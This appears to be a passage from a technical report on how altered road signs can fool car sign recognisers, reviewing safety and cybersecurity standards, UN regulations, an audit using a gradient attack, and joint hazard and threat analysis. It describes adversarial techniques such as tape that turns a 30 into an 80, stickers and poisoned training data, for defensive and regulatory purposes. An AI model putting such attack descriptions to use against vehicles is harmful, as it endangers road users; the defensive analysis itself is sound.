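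Breier and Hou offer a way to decide how strong the evidence should be. For attacks on chips, they accept a supplier's summary of its tests if severe damage is confined to one unit. They require test results that the carmaker can review if a successful attack extends to other units or if a comparable attack has already been published. An alteration that makes one recogniser misread a sign will probably do the same in every car with the same software, and several attacks on signs are public. By this reasoning, a manufacturer should have test results before it rates the feasibility of an attack using altered signs below high.

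The claim also needs a list of events that would reopen it. The list should include a newly published attack and a change to the recogniser, the map or how the car stores the signs it has detected. A cluster of identical misreadings near similar stickers should also reopen the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

An attacker can exploit the monitoring itself. In one of ENISA's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker repeatedly shows cars a sign that resembles a stop sign but has a different word on it. The cars stop and report the sign, and the manufacturer's staff correctly label it as one to ignore. After the next software update, the attacker alters real stop signs to look like the harmless one. ENISA rates the spread of this attack as medium instead of low, because the update carries the error to the whole fleet. Staff who correct the recogniser therefore have to check whether a new label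 could also apply to an altered genuine sign.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to manage vulnerabilities only until cybersecurity support ends, and many cars will remain on the road after that date. Their sign recognisers will stay the same while new ways of altering signs continue to appear.

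## Standards and regulations that join safety and security

An altered sign can fall outside both ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO/SAE 21434, which a team may decide not to apply to a camera. Other documents cover AI in vehicles or automated driving as a whole and could close this gap. The table shows where they stood in December 2026.

| Document | Bearing on altered signs | Evidence | Legal force |
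|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covers wrong outputs of AI; its scope does not mention attacks | Assurance argument | None by itself |
| UL 4600 | Names adversarial weaknesses of neural networks | Safety case | None by itself |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Has an annex on AI that was to cover safety and cybersecurity | Guidance on design and validation | None by itself |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Covers vehicle cybersecurity in general | Certified management system, approval of each vehicle type | Binding where countries apply it |
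| UN Regulation No. 157 | Covers Level 3 driving in general | Risk no higher than with a competent and careful driver | Binding where countries apply it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Covers Level 4 driving in general | The same comparison | Binding in the EU |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | Cover the whole driving task | Management system, tests, safety case, monitoring | Not yet in force |

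### Standards for AI in vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It requires developers to produce an assurance argument, which is in effect a safety case for the AI system. It covers dangerous behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". A recogniser that reads a 30 sign altered with tape as 80 has an output insufficiency, so the standard seems to cover this case. Unlike ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude cybersecurity threats.

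But it leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific standards. A team that wants to know whether an altered sign counts as a source of hazards therefore has to return to ISO 21448 and its exclusion. The contents list includes robust learning and data that differ from the training data, but has no heading on attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a provisional specification. According to Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), such documents are valid for three years and can be extended once for another three. ISO/PAS 8800 can therefore last until December 2030 at most. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October, ISO registered the first two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) on definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) on general requirements. Their scope refers to "AI errors" and again does not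 mention attacks.

ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) listed its Annex B as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", the most promising annex title in these standards. ISO describes the annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800, so it may have the same gap. UL 4600 covers adversarial vulnerabilities more directly. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it explicitly identifies them and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

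### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

The British standards body BSI has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for a neural network that detects road signs. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets three requirements for stop signs. The network must detect them in 95% of frames within 80 metres, correctly report that there is no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

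A network can meet the first requirement and still make persistent errors. Suppose it detects 19 stop signs in every frame and a twentieth in none. If developers average over all frames, the network scores 95% and passes, although the car drives through one stop sign in 20. The sign the network misses could easily be an altered one.

Hawkins then requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 under varying conditions. This score combines performance in finding, classifying and locating signs. Rain, fog and glare each have four levels, and ambient light, obscuration and damage each have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data must represent every viable combination. The example's 52,000 images show 43 types of sign, or about 1,200 images per type, which is too few to show each type in every combination even once. Some combinations are not viable, and the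 developers fill gaps with synthetic images, but coverage is still sparse.

The example does not include an attacker. Damage and obscuration could include vandalism, but they represent deliberate changes to a sign poorly. The obscuration levels are none, 10% and 50% of the sign, but a strip of tape that turns a 3 into an 8 may cover much less than 10%.

### Rules that bind manufacturers

UN Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and approval for each vehicle type. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues observed that the regulation did not consider AI-related aspects. The amendments proposed in June and July 2026, as listed by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, concern modified vehicles and reporting between approval authorities.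 They do not address altered signs.

Regulation No. 157 for Level 3 cars and EU Regulation 2022/1426 for Level 4 cars compare the system with a competent and careful driver. According to the Council of the EU, the list for the UN's June 2026 session included changes to No. 157 but not to No. 155. The comparison with a careful driver is useful for altered signs because it does not depend on anyone's intent. If someone alters a 30 sign with crude tape and people can still read the 30, a car that adopts 80 as the limit has done worse than a careful driver. If the tape makes people read 80 too, the car has done worse only if a careful driver would have noticed that 80 made no sense on a residential street. An approval authority would still have to decide whether to apply the comparison to attacks.

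The EU's rules on speed assistance include a test of whether a car reads signs, but the two-second deadline applies only to signs in good condition, so a car could meet it and still misread every sign with tape on it.

#### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations of their kind. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to show, through a safety case and a safety management system, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 defines SOTIF in similar terms, so a safety case for sign reading like the one outlined earlier could form part of the evidence.

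One of the two legal texts is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries have to put into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the required evidence as virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety case covering the entire driving task, and monitoring and reporting after release. The summary does not mention altered signs or adversarial inputs.

The other text is draft UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles. According to a notification the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, and countries can still choose not to apply it. The European Commission (2025) explains that UN regulations become part of EU type approval either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation, so No.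 185 would not necessarily replace the EU's own rules for Level 4 cars.

These rules could still cover altered signs later. The UN cybersecurity group's agenda for April 2026 included a review of the new regulation's security requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate group plans to submit a reference document on vehicle AI in June 2027. GlobalAutoRegs also lists at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

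### An audit of a sign recogniser

In a project funded by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Alagarswamy and colleagues drew up 50 requirements from existing standards to give auditors specific tests for AI. They tried three of the requirements on a sign recogniser that displays traffic signs to the driver. They chose this function after comparing ten driving functions because it was simple to audit and easy to attack, although its relevance to safety was low.

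A ResNet-18, a common image network, was trained on 43 types of German sign, with no disturbed images added to the training data.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No. 7: performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy must exceed 90% in simulated heavy rain | About 79%, fail |
| | The same threshold under a digital attack | About 21%, fail |
| No. 30: training, test and evaluation data are independent | Auditors check documents, code and data | Pass |
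| No. 33: the model's decisions are explained | Heat maps show which parts of 60 images per type affect the decision | Pass |

Chance does not explain the failure in rain, because with 2,580 test images the margin of error is less than two percentage points. But the 90% threshold was only an example, and it would be far too low for a car that acts on signs without a driver.

The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to increase the network's error. Its strength was 0.3. If this is the maximum change to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, as is usual for this attack, the changes would be plainly visible. The attacker also needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. The 21% therefore does not estimate how the network would perform on signs with tape on them, and Alagarswamy and colleagues consider tests of physical attacks more important.

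Requirement 7 treats rain and attacks as two kinds of worst case, so an auditor must consider both. The two results mean different things, though, because developers can estimate how often it rains but not how often somebody will attack.

The network passed requirement 33 because its heat maps were centred on the signs and not on the background. The same network failed in rain and under attack, so using the sign rather than the background did not make it robust. A recogniser fooled by tape on a numeral could also produce a heat map centred on the sign, because the tape is on the sign.

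### One item and two tables

Pavlitska and colleagues propose running the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 side by side. Both analyses start from the same item definition, which describes a camera-based perception module that detects objects and recognises signs in a car with Level 3 automation or above. The safety analysts look for ways the module could malfunction, while the security analysts list what needs protection, such as the sensor data and the module's outputs. Each group identifies its own scenarios and rates them on its own scale. The hazard analysis produces safety goals, and the threat analysis produces decisions on how to treat each risk.

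Lack of robustness, meaning sensitivity to small changes in the input, appears on both sides.

| Analysis | Scenario | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A crafted input causes a misclassification and unsafe behaviour | Controllability C3, because no driver can take over at Level 4 and above |
| Threat | A crafted object in the scene adds noise to the sensor data | Medium feasibility, high risk |
| Threat | Somebody puts manipulated images into the training data | High feasibility, high risk |
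| Threat | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium feasibility, high risk |

The overlap is less informative than it seems, because the hazard in the first row is also an attack. Pavlitska and colleagues argue that the sensitivity that attacks exploit also causes accidental failures, but the hazard table has no accidental example under robustness. For traffic signs, the obvious example would be low sun that makes a 3 look like an 8. Listing an attack as a hazard also makes exposure hard to rate, since attacks have no reliable frequency.

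The controllability ratings are also inconsistent about whether the car has a driver. Robustness is rated C3 because there is no driver to fall back on, while implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, are rated C2 because "driver can possibly regain control". Without a driver, implausible outputs would also be C3, which normally raises the integrity level by one step. Part of the reported difference in safety between the two weaknesses may therefore come from this inconsistency.

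The feasibility ratings do not match the example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 very well. The sticker is rated "medium" because the attacker has to be physically close, but the attack-vector approach would rate it very low. The earlier attack-potential ratings ranged from high for tape to very low for a new computed pattern, which a single rating for all stickers does not reflect. The "high" rating for manipulated training data also depends on whether outsiders can contribute images to the manufacturer's dataset.

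The paper also states that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, which is misleading even if the exact term is absent. The overview table in the standard's introduction names AI-based algorithms, the 2021 draft has an annex section on machine learning, and ISO/PAS 8800 cites Annex D.2 of the published edition as a source for its concepts. The paper's comparison of standards also lists ISO 21448 as covering robustness.

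### One analysis or two

The main argument for a single analysis is that it prevents two teams from each leaving altered signs to the other. Pavlitska and colleagues add that some failures spread between safety and security, so neither analysis can fully describe them alone. A single team would also see at once when a measure against random errors helps an attacker, as did the rule that slowed a car's reaction to jamming in Shimizu and colleagues' simulation. BMW combined ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in one framework, which shows that a manufacturer can merge analyses when most of the work is the same.

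The analyses of tape and low sun have less work in common, because safety analysts measure how often a condition occurs and security analysts estimate how much effort an attack takes. Putting both on one scale would mean converting "five minutes and a roll of tape" into a number of attacks per year, which would be a guess. The analyses also change at different times, since a newly published attack can suddenly invalidate a feasibility rating without affecting the statistics for low sun. Manufacturers need a separate approval for cybersecurity in any case.

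The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because even the joint workflow keeps two tables and two scales. For traffic signs, the best arrangement is probably one item definition and one list of dangerous behaviours, followed by two ratings and a fixed exchange of results. The exchange could look like this.

| Finding | Who passes it on | What the other team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser confuses 3 and 8 in glare | Safety | Tests whether tape that closes the gaps in a 3 has the same effect |
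| A short strip at one point on a 30 sign produces 80 | Security | Tests whether dirt or the shadow of a twig at that point does too |
| A false 80 in a 30 zone can kill a pedestrian | Safety | Rates the impact as severe |
| Somebody has published a new way to alter signs | Security | Checks whether the car's limit on speed increases still contains the harm |

A planned addition to ISO/SAE 21434 may help by giving the exchange a common way to state how much protection is enough. Wooderson describes "targeted attack feasibility", the rating that an attack should have after the developers have added their protection. A carmaker could specify this rating to its supplier. If the carmaker wants the feasibility of a false speed limit to be low, the attack must score at least 20 points on the attack-potential scale, but an attack with tape scores 1. If the tape is neat enough to fool people, the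 camera supplier cannot meet the target alone, so the carmaker would have to add a map check or limit how the car responds.

Someone also has to make sure that the exchange happens, because the note on coordination in ISO/SAE 21434 does not require it. The safety case under the new UN rules would be a suitable place to check this. An approval authority could ask the manufacturer to show, for each dangerous misreading, the measured error rate and the easiest known way to cause the misreading on purpose.
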